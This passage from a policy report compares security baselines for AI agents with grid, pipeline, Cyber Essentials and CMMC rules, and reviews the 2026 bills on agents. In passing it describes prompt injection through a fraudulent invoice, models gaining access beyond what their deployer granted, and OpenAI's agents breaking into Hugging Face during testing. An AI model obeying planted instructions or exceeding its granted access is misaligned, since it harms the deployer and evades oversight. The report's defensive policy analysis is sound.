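Deployers could instead split the work among ten agents with limited permissions and classify each as low impact. The grid has had a similar problem, because attackers could do serious damage by taking over many small sites at once. In December 2025, attackers hit more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland and disrupted their communications with the grid operator, though the farms kept producing power. In March 2026, FERC (2026) approved a standard that strengthens low-impact systems' protection against coordinated attacks. It requires companies to detect intrusions and add password safeguards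 for remote users, according to T&D World's *FERC Approves Rules to Strengthen Reliability of American Power Grid*. A sensible rule for agents would consider the combined access of all agents that share an operator, a vendor or a set of credentials.

Tiers based on access assume that an agent has only the access its deployer gave it. A model that is good at hacking may get more, and adding up permissions can't account for that. Its capabilities would then matter too.

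### Fines and audit findings

The largest publicly known CIP penalty is $10 million, which an electricity company agreed to pay in January 2019 for 127 violations. NERC rated 13 of them as serious risks, 62 as moderate and 52 as minimal. Some of the violations had lasted for years, and NERC put much of the blame on inattentive managers and departments that did not work together.

The penalty averaged about $79,000 per violation. NERC withheld the company's name, but press reports identified it as Duke Energy. If they were right, the fine was about 0.04% of the company's 2018 revenue of about $24 billion. At today's maximum rate, a single violation lasting a week could cost more than the whole settlement, so the legal maximum is a poor predictor of what companies pay.

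Since 2020, FERC and NERC have kept their filings on CIP violations confidential because the details could help attackers. The concern is reasonable, but the secrecy prevents outsiders from knowing how often companies break the rules or whether fines have increased. A regulator could publish yearly totals for each control and tier without naming anyone.

FERC staff publish general lessons from their audits. In 2026 they found generators operating before their owners had registered them, and affiliates and vendors controlling groups of generators, according to *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* by the security consultancy Ampyx Cyber. Some of these shared control centres were rated low-impact. The staff also drew attention to the access that companies give AI tools. In all of these findings, according to Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP*, systems could do more than the companies'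 own reviews had assessed.

Reviews of AI tools are especially likely to become outdated. The CIP standards require companies to keep a record of each important system's software, open ports and security patches, and to check changes against it. According to Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities*, a vendor can change an AI tool's behaviour by updating the model behind it, without altering anything in that record. Such an update is less risky if the utility limits the tool's permissions outside the model, but the utility still needs to know when the vendor adds a new tool or connection.

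These audits uncovered the problems without relying on a breach to expose them, which is an advantage over HIPAA enforcement. They also show that inspections can find gaps in who and what the rules cover, as well as missing controls.

### Why the lack of a blackout proves little

No cyberattack has caused a large blackout in North America. This is weak evidence that the CIP standards work, because such blackouts are so rare that there might have been none anyway. Companies have had to comply with some version of the standards for about 16 years. If hackers would otherwise have caused an average of one large blackout every 20 years, and these were independent events, the chance of seeing none in 16 years would still be e^(−16/20), or about 45%.

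A foreign government that can cut the power may wait for a war to do it, so a network can be badly compromised for years without an outage. According to a government advisory that FERC cites, Volt Typhoon's hackers had copied databases of user accounts, which could help them disrupt electrical substations.

In the best-known successful attack, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015. They used stolen credentials to connect remotely to regional electricity companies, which did not require a second login factor. CIP's remote access rule addresses this weakness, which is some evidence that CIP contains sensible controls. But the Ukrainian companies ran local distribution networks, and the US law behind CIP excludes most such facilities.

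The impact tiers would allow a better test. Power stations just above and below the 1,500-megawatt line are probably similar, except that stricter rules apply to the larger ones. A regulator could hire testers to try to break into a random sample of both and compare the results. The same method would work for AI agents just above and below a tier boundary, and it would give results in months rather than decades.

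### Pipelines before and after the Colonial attack

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) oversees the security of American pipelines. Until 2021 it relied on voluntary guidelines and a small pipeline security staff, which the Government Accountability Office reported in 2018 had shrunk to one person in 2014 before recovering to six. TSA had offered to review Colonial Pipeline's cybersecurity before the attack, but the company postponed the review, citing the pandemic and an office move.

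On 7 May 2021, Colonial Pipeline found a ransom note on its computers. The criminals had used a stolen password to log in to a remote-access account that the company no longer used and that had no multi-factor login. The ransomware hit Colonial's office network rather than its pumps and valves, but the company shut down the whole pipeline in case the ransomware spread. The pipeline, which carried about 45% of the fuel used on the East Coast, stayed closed for five days. Petrol stations ran out of fuel, and Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million.

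The Colonial Pipeline attack is one of the strongest cases for a simple baseline. An access review that closed unused accounts, or an enforced requirement for multi-factor authentication, would probably have kept the attackers out. Better separation between the office network and the pipeline's controls might have let Colonial keep pumping after the attackers got in.

TSA issued its first mandatory directive three weeks after the attack. It required operators to report incidents within 12 hours, appoint a cybersecurity coordinator and compare their practices with the guidelines. A second directive in July set specific technical measures and deadlines, most of which TSA kept confidential. Operators objected that it treated the computers that control pumps and valves too much like office computers. Patching a control system may mean stopping equipment, testing the patch and waiting for the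 manufacturer's approval, while an office laptop may need only a restart.

TSA rewrote the second directive in July 2022. The new version required operators to keep pipelines running safely if their office network was compromised, control access to critical systems, monitor for intrusions and patch according to risk. Each operator had to propose its own measures, get TSA's approval, follow the approved plan and regularly test whether the measures worked.

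TSA's rewritten pipeline rules combined what Coglianese and Lazer call outcome rules and management rules. Operators wrote their own plans, but TSA had to approve them, which was much stricter than letting firms write any plan they liked. Frontier developers in California also write their own frameworks, but no official has to approve them. Approving plans takes skilled staff. TSA could review plans for the roughly 100 pipeline operators it considered most critical, but doing the same for every business with an AI agent would be hard, so individual approval would probably have to be limited to the highest tier.

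TSA's haste had benefits, because the first directive gave operators clear duties within weeks. Its simple requirements mostly survived, though TSA later extended the reporting deadline to 24 hours. Problems arose when TSA prescribed technical steps for equipment that varied between operators. A rushed law on AI agents could safely require deployers to keep an inventory, close unused accounts and report incidents. Lawmakers should be more careful about setting a time limit for every software update or requiring a person to approve every action.

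### How long a standard takes

NERC's process has the opposite problem.

| Rule | Work began | Regulator approved or issued it | Companies must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised CIP standards for virtual machines | 2016 | March 2026 | 2028 |
| Monitoring inside the grid's networks | January 2022 | June 2025 | About 2028; about 2030 for many companies |
| TSA's second pipeline directive | May 2021 | July 2021; rewritten July 2022 | From July 2021, with deadlines for each measure |

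A virtual machine is a simulated computer, and one physical machine can run many of them. Companies have used them for decades, but until recently the CIP standards were largely designed for physical devices behind a fixed perimeter, as Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) explains. In July 2024, NERC asked FERC to approve new wording, and the changes will take effect in 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026).

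Industrial Defender's *FERC and NERC Strengthen CIP Standards* dates FERC's first network monitoring proposal to January 2022, ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Inside Privacy's *FERC Finalizes New Internal Network Security Monitoring Requirements for Bulk Electric Systems* says companies have about three years from FERC's approval to comply, and many have two more years. An equally slow rule for agents might not take effect until several generations of models had been replaced.

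Some of this delay is useful, because electricity companies may need to buy and test equipment, and a bad rule could itself cause an outage. But some of it comes from a backlog. NERC told FERC that in November 2024 it was working on 82 outstanding orders to write or change standards. Industry associations wanted FERC to let NERC decide when to finish extending the monitoring rule. FERC instead set a 12-month deadline, and approved the extended version in August 2026, as Ampyx Cyber's *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline* reports. This narrow change with a firm deadline took about 14 months from order to approval, much less time than the original standard took.

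The CIP rules that have lasted best do not depend on a particular technology. The first version already required companies to block traffic by default, which works for virtual machines as well as physical ones. The rules that described devices needed rewriting. NERC's *CIP-005-8 Technical Rationale* (2024) explains that newer approaches to security do not rely on a network perimeter. Lawmakers could therefore put lasting duties for agents, such as limiting access and recording actions, in a statute and leave file formats, login methods and time limits to a regulator.

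That regulator could also issue temporary directives, as TSA does, that expire after a year unless renewed. Each renewal prompts TSA to reconsider the details and gives operators a chance to object, but operators can't be sure what the next year's rules will be. In November 2024, more than three years after the Colonial attack, TSA proposed permanent regulations to replace the directives.

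## Baselines imposed through government contracts: UK Cyber Essentials and US defence suppliers

Governments can also impose a security baseline as customers. A contract clause binds only suppliers who want the work, but a government can add one without giving a regulator power over a whole industry. The Stop Rogue AI Act, one of the bills on agents proposed in 2026, also has a contractor provision.

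The British government asks many of its suppliers for a Cyber Essentials certificate, which covers five basic controls. The scheme offers some evidence on whether a short list of controls reduces harm. The US Department of Defense sets 110 requirements for contractors that hold sensitive data, and checking them at tens of thousands of firms has proved hard.

### Five controls for British suppliers

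Cyber Essentials grew out of an investigation by CESG, the forerunner of the National Cyber Security Centre, into attacks on several large organisations. The attackers were capable, but according to NCSC their techniques were not cutting-edge, and one or more of five controls would have stopped the attacks from progressing:

- Firewalls block unwanted connections from the internet.
- Secure configuration means changing default passwords and removing software and accounts that nobody needs.
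- Security update management means fixing serious flaws within 14 days of a patch becoming available.
- User access control gives people only the access their work requires, with multi-factor login for cloud services.
- Malware protection stops malicious programs from running.

Since October 2014, suppliers have needed a Cyber Essentials certificate for central government contracts that involve handling personal information or providing certain IT products and services. Any other organisation can apply voluntarily. For the basic certificate, a firm fills in a questionnaire, a senior person signs it and an outside body reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the firm's computers.

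Few organisations have volunteered for Cyber Essentials certification. The Record reports that just over 31,000 of the more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate at the end of February 2024.

The furniture manufacturer could get a certificate without doing much to secure its invoice agent. User access control covers least privilege and the removal of old accounts. But the firewall rules mainly concern incoming connections, and the scheme does not require audit logs, so the agent could reach the whole internet and leave no record of what it sent.

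### What the controls would have stopped

The best-known test of the five controls is a Lancaster University study funded by the British government, *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* (Such, Vidler and colleagues, 2015). It examined whether the controls would have protected small firms' networks against a sample of 200 known vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet. The study found that the controls mitigated 99% of them, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Urges Organizations to Get Cyber Essentials Certified* notes.

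That figure applies to a narrow class of attack. A follow-up article in 2019, *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, concludes that the controls work well against the attacks they were designed to stop, which exploit flaws remotely with widely available tools. The figure also depends on the assumption that firms had set up the controls properly. The test did not measure whether certified firms had done so, or whether they suffered fewer attacks.

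*Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024) instead uses 45 reports of real attacks, obtained from a company that manages other firms' security. The researchers reconstructed each attack step by step and looked for points where a control could have interrupted it. The five controls could have stopped most attacks in their first stage. Once an attacker was further inside, firms also needed backups, trained staff, logging and monitoring. Change Healthcare and Capita needed these measures too, because their attackers spent days inside the network.

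Neither result transfers easily to agents. A fraudulent invoice with hidden instructions arrives by email, a route the manufacturer deliberately left open, and no patch removes the model's tendency to follow such instructions. Cyber Essentials would do more against a thief who exploits an unpatched computer to steal the agent's credentials.

### The 92% figure

The British government's main evidence that Cyber Essentials works comes from insurance claims. In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a speech marking the scheme's tenth anniversary, the cybersecurity minister Feryal Clark said that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim than uncertified ones, and that this proved the scheme worked.

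The lower rate of insurance claims among certified firms doesn't show that certification works, because of selection bias. Firms that volunteer for a security certificate are probably more careful than other firms, and careful firms would make fewer claims anyway. Suppose 4 in every 1,000 careful firms make a claim in a year, compared with 50 in every 1,000 careless ones. If only careful firms got certified and nearly all the rest were careless, certified firms would make about 92% fewer claims even if the certificate had no effect.

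Selection would have to be very strong to produce so large a gap on its own, so the controls probably explain some of it. An earlier figure of 80% fewer claims used a better comparison group. According to CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024), it compared certified organisations with others that had the same insurance policy. This removes differences between policies, but the firms themselves could still differ. CyberSmart, which sells certification, also notes that many providers include free insurance with the certificate. Firms that got their insurance this way might forget to claim, which would make the certificate seem more effective than it is.

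The government also commissioned Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024). Its survey found that 82% of the scheme's users were confident that the controls protected them against common threats, and 80% thought that the controls reduced their risks. These users had chosen to get the certificate or needed it for a contract. Their opinions help indicate whether firms find the scheme worthwhile, but not how many attacks it prevented.

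A requirement is a better test when it applies to firms that did not volunteer. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs* describes a wealth management company that required more than 2,800 partner firms to get Cyber Essentials Plus and then reported about 80% fewer security incidents. Careless firms could not opt out, which mostly removes the usual selection problem. But there was no comparison group, and incidents might have fallen for other reasons, such as better email filtering. The company may also have acted after an unusually bad year, when some improvement was likely anyway.

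This is still the closest thing to evidence for a small mandatory baseline. The government could get stronger evidence cheaply by offering free certification to a random half of interested small firms and comparing the two groups' insurance claims over the next few years. Regulators could test a baseline for agents the same way, comparing incidents before making the rules mandatory for everyone.

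### Which controls matter most

Insurers also have data on individual controls, since they ask customers about their security and later see who files claims. The broker Marsh McLennan compared questionnaires with claims in *Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments* (2023). Firms that hardened their systems, by applying secure settings and removing what they didn't need, were almost six times less likely to have an incident. Patching serious flaws within seven days halved the likelihood of an incident. Firms that used multi-factor login broadly were only 1.4 times less likely to suffer a successful attack.

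This low figure for multi-factor login is surprising, since attackers got into both Change Healthcare and Colonial Pipeline because it was missing. The figure may be low because insurers often require multi-factor login, so most customers say they have it, including some that haven't enabled it on every server. The comparison would then be between firms with good coverage and firms with patchy coverage, rather than between firms with and without the control.

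Coalition, an American cyber insurer, avoids part of this problem by scanning its customers' systems from outside. Its *2024 Cyber Claims Report* found that customers with a certain Cisco firewall exposed to the internet were nearly five times more likely to make a claim. Because a firewall is a security product, an insurer relying on a questionnaire might have counted it in the customer's favour.

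The Cyber AB (2026), the non-profit body that accredits assessors for American defence suppliers, had to meet the 110 requirements itself. From that experience, it ranked multi-factor login first, followed by access control and least privilege, then audit logging and patching, and it considered the paperwork least useful. This is one organisation's judgement. Selection bias also limits the insurance figures, because a firm that patches quickly probably does many other things well.

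None of these rankings covers agents. Hardening is the control a deployer could apply most directly, by removing every tool, connection and permission the agent doesn't use. Multi-factor login would probably rank lower, since an agent cannot use it in the ordinary way. Evidence about human logins can't show how high egress control should rank.

### The 110 requirements for US defence suppliers

The Pentagon relies on about 200,000 private companies, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Many hold "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret, such as drawings of a part for a military aircraft. Since 2016 the Pentagon has required these contractors to meet the 110 security requirements in NIST SP 800-171.

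The list covers most of the controls an agent would need. It requires least privilege and limits access to authorised users and the "processes acting on behalf of" them, which would include an agent. It also requires firms to keep and protect audit logs, and to block network traffic unless they have specifically allowed it. Its main gap is that the version now in force does not explicitly require firms to review every account's permissions on a schedule.

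At first, contractors signed a contract that included a promise to comply, and the Pentagon rarely checked whether they did. In 2019 its inspector general found that contractors did not consistently implement the requirements. The Pentagon responded in 2020 with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which was meant to verify that contractors met the existing requirements. After complaints about cost and complexity, it simplified the programme to three levels.

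| Level | Information the contractor handles | Requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary contract information that is not for public release | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The contractor, or an outside assessor if the information is defence-related, every three years |
| 3 | The most critical controlled information | The same 110, plus 24 more | Government assessors, every three years |

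Contractors at every level must also affirm each year that they still comply. The levels resemble the grid's impact tiers more than a compute threshold because they depend on how sensitive the data is. A small machine shop with one sensitive drawing can therefore face the same 110 requirements as a large aircraft manufacturer.

### Inflated scores and the False Claims Act

Since late 2020, contractors have had to give the Pentagon a score for their own compliance. A firm starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each missing requirement, depending on how important that requirement is. The lowest possible score is −203.

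MORSE Corp, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142. According to the Justice Department, MORSE did not correct the score until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena. The Georgia Tech Research Corporation, which handles research contracts for the university, reported a score of 98. The government alleged that this score was for an imaginary computing environment rather than any system that handled the contract data.

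Both cases ended in settlements under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. MORSE settled for $4.6 million and Georgia Tech for $875,000, according to Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause*. Hive Systems points out that a false certification creates liability even without a breach. The government can therefore act before an attacker finds the weakness, whereas HIPAA's enforcers usually act afterwards.

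Whistleblowers also receive a share of what the government recovers under the act, typically 15% to 30%. This gives someone who knows about a false score a strong reason to report it, and whistleblowers started both cases. A baseline for agents could use the same incentive, because an engineer who set up an agent's permissions knows far more about them than a visiting auditor. But the incentive works only if an insider knows the truth and is willing to report it, and the False Claims Act applies only where government money is involved.

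Two settlements can't show how common inflated scores are. The Cyber AB says contractors were misreporting their compliance before CMMC, but it would lose its main purpose if the Pentagon trusted self-assessment. Its account of its own experience is more persuasive. It found its self-assessments less rigorous than the practice assessment and the government assessment that followed. It explains that security staff who report a gap to their managers may seem to be admitting poor work, so even an honest company's self-assessment can be too generous.

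More recent industry surveys show the same pattern. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports that contractors' scores reached a record high while contractors doubted their accuracy. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) covers surveys by Kiteworks and CyberSheath, which both sell compliance products or services to contractors and benefit from such worries.

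### Why the Pentagon suspended certification

CMMC's final programme rule took effect in December 2024. The Pentagon then planned to introduce CMMC into contracts in four phases over three years. Phase 1 began on 10 November 2025 and relied mostly on self-assessment. From 10 November 2026, Phase 2 would have made outside certification a normal condition for contracts involving sensitive defence information. Phase 4 would have applied the requirements across the Pentagon's contracts from 10 November 2028.

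The Pentagon suspended Phase 2 on 13 July 2026, four months before it was due to begin. The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) also suspends the later milestones but keeps self-assessment and the duty to protect data. The department plans some government-led assessments in the meantime. Byte Back (2026), a law blog, reports that officials told contracting staff to remove requirements for outside certification from new solicitations and existing contracts.

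The official reasons for the suspension were cost, bureaucracy and what the department called "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026). Cost estimates vary widely. GAO gives the Pentagon's range as $4,042 to $117,768 per assessment, depending on the type. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reports that the Small Business Administration puts the total for a small firm at about $593,800 with an outside assessment and $388,600 with self-assessment.

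These figures measure different things. The Department of War's *CMMC FAQs* explains that the Pentagon leaves out the cost of implementing the 110 requirements because contractors were already required to meet them. That would be reasonable if contractors had done the work, but many hadn't. CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* notes that fixing gaps can cost more than the assessment, since a firm may need new login tools, encryption or a separate network.

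If the Small Business Administration's two figures describe comparable firms, self-assessment would save only about a third of the total, leaving a cost of about $388,600. So a contractor that saved a lot from the suspension was probably planning to fix security problems only because an assessor was coming.

Contractors' comments partly support this interpretation. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause* relays a report on internal Pentagon summaries of 997 responses, 509 of them from defence contractors. Respondents often complained about software licences, documentation and uncertainty over which information they had to protect. Some also objected to assessors' fees.

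Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said that more than half the respondents supported the pause and some kind of reform. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) quotes Davies as saying that "compliance doesn't equal security" and that the Pentagon wants to move away from assessments at a single point in time. Davies also criticised CMMC for protecting data but not the machines on a manufacturer's production line.

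Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that a Pentagon task force had outlined possible changes by late October. Hive Systems lists clearer guidance for assessors, credit for certificates under other schemes, and a narrower restart of Phase 2. These were only options, and there was no official date for restarting certification.

### How many assessors would it take?

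A rough calculation makes the shortage of assessors easier to judge. About 76,598 companies would need an outside Level 2 certificate, according to Infonaligy's *Only 1,042 of 76,598 Companies Have CMMC Level 2 Certification*. The Cyber AB counts just over 1,100 certified assessors, who work for about 110 approved assessment firms. Each assessment needs at least three assessors. Suppose a team takes two and a half weeks to prepare, conduct and write up an assessment, and so completes 20 a year.

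teams = 1,100 ÷ 3 ≈ 367

assessments a year = 367 × 20 ≈ 7,300

time for one round = 76,598 ÷ 7,300 ≈ 10.5 years

Certificates last three years, so the first ones would expire long before assessors finished certifying every supplier that needs one. Certifying them all on time would take about 25,500 assessments a year and roughly 3,800 assessors, about three and a half times as many as there are now. The Cyber AB has suggested cutting the minimum assessment team to two people, which would raise capacity to 11,000 assessments a year, but a full round would still take about seven years.

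The result depends heavily on the assumed 20 assessments a year. *CMMC Bottleneck*, by ISI, a company that advises contractors, gives a much higher capacity of 1,496 assessments, apparently per month. That would require each three-person team to finish about one a week, which seems fast for an assessment of 110 requirements. Even at that rate, one round would take a little over four years.

ISI also found that assessors were using only about 8% of that capacity, because most contractors were not ready for an assessment. This is consistent with the Cyber AB's total of about 2,000 certificates since early 2025, or a little over 100 a month. But ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* described long waits and high fees in May 2026. Both accounts could be true if assessors spent much of their time on advice and practice assessments, as ISI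 reports.

So the Pentagon was mostly predicting a shortage of assessors, not describing one that existed in 2026. Contractors waited until a deadline approached, which left assessors with little certification work. A firm deadline would have brought assessors thousands of contractors at once. The Cyber AB expected to have enough assessors by the end of 2028. GAO found in March 2026 that the Pentagon had not documented a plan in case private assessors couldn't meet demand. Officials could issue waivers, but GAO warned that frequent waivers could undermine the programme.

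### Checking agents by machine

A three-year certificate would suit AI agents even less than it suits defence contractors, because an agent's permissions may change several times a week. The Cyber AB says that a contractor that makes a significant change to a network certified under CMMC has to pay for another complete assessment, and warns that this discourages firms from improving their security. A deployer might likewise keep an agent's unsafe connection to avoid another assessment. The Cyber AB recommends "delta" assessments, which would cover only what had changed, and credit for firms that monitor their controls continuously.

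Agents have an advantage here, because software can test their limits as well as compare their settings with an approved list. For the invoice agent, a test program could try to reach an unapproved website, request a €184,000 payment from a test account and edit the supplier register, and confirm that all three attempts failed and appeared in the log. The manufacturer could run these tests cheaply after every change.

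Such tests would still miss poorly chosen permissions, as Capita's reviews did, and any agent the company had lost track of. A company that runs the tests itself could also switch off a test it was failing, so the results would need to go directly to someone outside the company, or at least into a record the company can't edit.

Human assessors could concentrate on these problems. If automated tests let one assessor review a company in two days, instead of three people taking two and a half weeks, each of the 1,100 CMMC assessors could do 110 reviews a year. Together they could review 121,000 companies, enough for a yearly visit to every contractor that needs a Level 2 certificate. The two-day figure is an assumption, and a company with hundreds of agents would need longer. The Cyber AB supports exploring AI tools for assessments, but says that the international standards behind certification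 require a person to make the final decision.

Even this pace would be far too slow for a rule that covered every deployer. Those 1,100 assessors would need more than 40 years to assess Britain's 5 million eligible organisations, and many small firms already run agents or soon will. Outside assessors could realistically visit only deployers whose agents could do serious damage, plus a random sample of the others. The rest would have to rely on automated tests and signed declarations, with penalties for false declarations even if no breach has occurred.

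## Security rules written for AI agents in 2026

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed any of the three main bills on AI agents. The Stop Rogue AI Act comes closest to a security baseline, but its standards would be voluntary for most organisations. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act is mainly about competition between consumer agents, and the AI Kill Switch Act uses a capability trigger. Several governments have published advice on agents, but it isn't binding by itself. EU law contains binding duties for some agents, though the main ones don't apply until December 2027.

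### The Stop Rogue AI Act

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in the House on 9 September 2026. It would direct NIST, the US standards agency, to write standards, guidelines and best practices for organisations that run agents. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Gottheimer's office, lists four things the standards would help organisations do:

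- Keep a continuous inventory of every agent on their systems.
- Verify who built and operates each agent without relying on the vendor's word.
- Monitor agents in real time for prompt injection, data theft and behaviour outside approved limits.
- Allow, deny or revoke an agent's access at any time.

*New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that NIST would have a year from the bill's enactment to write the standards, which would also cover tamper-proof logs of what agents do.

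The sponsors say the inventory comes first because most organisations can't tell how many unauthorised agents they have. An employee can start one, and a vendor can include one in a software update. Earlier cases support this priority. Change Healthcare lost track of the server its attackers used to get in, and firms subject to the card standard were particularly bad at keeping inventories.

The bill calls for a machine-readable inventory, which software can compare with live systems. The furniture manufacturer's entry for its invoice agent might list the agent's owner, its model, the two database tables it reads, its payment key, its approved addresses and the date of its last access review. Every night, a program could check which keys had been used to contact the payment service and raise an alert about any missing from the inventory. It would miss an agent using an employee's login, because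 the agent's requests would look like the employee's. A useful inventory therefore also requires a rule that every agent have its own account.

"Tamper-proof" is a slight exaggeration, since the usual method makes tampering detectable rather than impossible. It relies on a hash, a calculation that turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the text produces a completely different fingerprint. Each log entry's fingerprint also covers the one before it:

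fingerprint of entry n = hash(entry n + fingerprint of entry n − 1)

If someone alters entry 40 in a log of 1,000, the fingerprints from entry 40 onwards no longer match. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the deployer also has to send the latest fingerprint to an outsider, perhaps every hour. The intruder could then rewrite without detection only the entries added since the last fingerprint was sent. But the method can't detect an action that the log never recorded, so the bank and the database need their own records of what the agent asked them to do.

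Gottheimer's summary does not mention two of the four controls in the invoice example, egress control and scheduled access reviews. NIST could add both. "Approved limits" can include network addresses, and the power to revoke access is less useful unless someone must consider using it by a set date.

The standards would be voluntary for most organisations. Gottheimer's office says federal contractors and agencies would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents, while Sabin more cautiously describes a push for contractors to meet the standards. Either way, the bill would rely on procurement, and the Pentagon's experience suggests contractors will overstate their compliance if nobody checks. The sponsors' summary does not mention inspections or fines.

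*US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (IANS, 2026) reports that Gottheimer compared the bill to a driving licence for every agent. The comparison overstates what the bill requires, because most businesses could run an agent without meeting any NIST standard, whereas police can stop an unlicensed driver.

The bill's supporters include the advocacy groups AI Policy Network and Alliance for Secure AI, and the companies Palo Alto Networks, GoDaddy and Infoblox. At least two of the companies have a commercial interest. Palo Alto Networks sells security software, and Infoblox, which praised the idea of finding agents through the domain name system (the internet's address book), sells tools for managing that system. A public directory could help a company check an agent whose operator has registered it. It would be much less useful for finding an agent that an employee had set up without telling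 anyone.

### The AI AGENT Act

Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released a draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The draft's official purpose is to promote competition and make it cheaper for consumers to switch between online services (*Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026*, 2026). Tech Policy Press describes it as the first draft federal law to deal with the power of AI agents, designed as consumer protection for online commerce.

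The bill would let people appoint a "custodial user agent" to act for them online, for example by shopping or booking travel. CyberScoop reports that it would apply to platforms with more than 50 million monthly customers or subscribers. Users of those platforms could choose an agent provider that meets security and identity standards set by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. *AI AGENT Act* (2026), a summary from Warner's office, also lists a duty of loyalty to the user, limits on making money from the user's data and an FTC registry of trusted agents. Sabin reports that independent bodies would vet the providers.

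Unlike a security baseline, this bill would let agents reach more systems. That adds security risk, because a shopping agent with access to more websites will read more text from strangers, some of which may contain hidden instructions. Vetting should keep out careless or dishonest providers, but a careful provider's agent can still have too much access to a customer's accounts, and a duty of loyalty does not specify which permissions an engineer should remove.

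The registry could help with identity, which a firewall does not solve. *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (Greig and Smalley, 2026) reports that several US banks have said they can't tell whether an agent that enters an account is rogue or working for the customer. If registered agents had to prove their identity cryptographically, banks could recognise them and treat other automated visitors with more suspicion. The invoice agent would gain little, because it uses a business connection to one bank that already knows its key.

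Some companies would rather block AI agents. The Record reported in November that United Airlines, citing cyber threats, planned to stop customers from using them. Warner's bill would make it harder for the large platforms it covers to block agents, at least approved ones.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, announced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could order developers to do so in an emergency.

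The bill, H.R. 9917, has two tests. The company must have earned at least $500 million in related revenue in the previous calendar year, and the computing used to develop the AI must have been worth more than $100 million. DHS would value the computing at prevailing US cloud prices, according to Tom's Hardware. The second test is therefore a compute threshold in dollars. A rough conversion to operations assumes that renting an NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip, costs $2 an hour and that the chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training.

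chip-hours = $100 million ÷ $2 = 50 million

compute = 50 million × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The dollar threshold buys about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is between the EU's threshold and California's. If the price per operation halved, the same money would buy about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the threshold measured in compute would double. A dollar threshold stays closer to the frontier as chips get cheaper, but it also becomes easier for a developer to train a dangerous model for less than the threshold and escape the law. According to PolicyRisk, DHS would have to update the coverage rules within 90 days of enactment and every year thereafter. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the state's definitions.

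The House bill's penalties would be much larger than California's. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), on Lieu's website, puts them at up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency shutdown order. Companies would also need to be able to cut off individual users, report certain incidents, and preserve evidence such as model weights and operating records.

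A kill switch mostly limits damage after something has gone wrong. If the manufacturer noticed strange payments, the model's developer could suspend its account, but a fraudster might need only a few minutes to take the money. A full shutdown would also stop the model for every other customer, perhaps including hospitals, so officials would be reluctant to order one. The bill sensibly lets DHS start with milder measures, such as limiting a model's capabilities or access to it.

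Lieu's office argues that the government needs a clear legal process for shutting down AI models because it has already had to improvise one. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says that the Commerce Department "awkwardly" used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities. The announcement also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll shows that the idea is popular, but most people would probably support an off switch before hearing about its possible drawbacks.

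The sponsors present the bill as a response to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but the printed text in *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its agents' role. PolicyRisk reports that a major incident outside testing would count if it killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage. The break-in would not meet that criterion, because it happened during testing and killed nobody. Warner had also released the draft AI AGENT Act before OpenAI's disclosure.

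| | Stop Rogue AI Act | AI AGENT Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Federal agencies and contractors; voluntary for everyone else | Providers of agents that act for users online, and very large platforms | Companies with high revenue from very expensive models |
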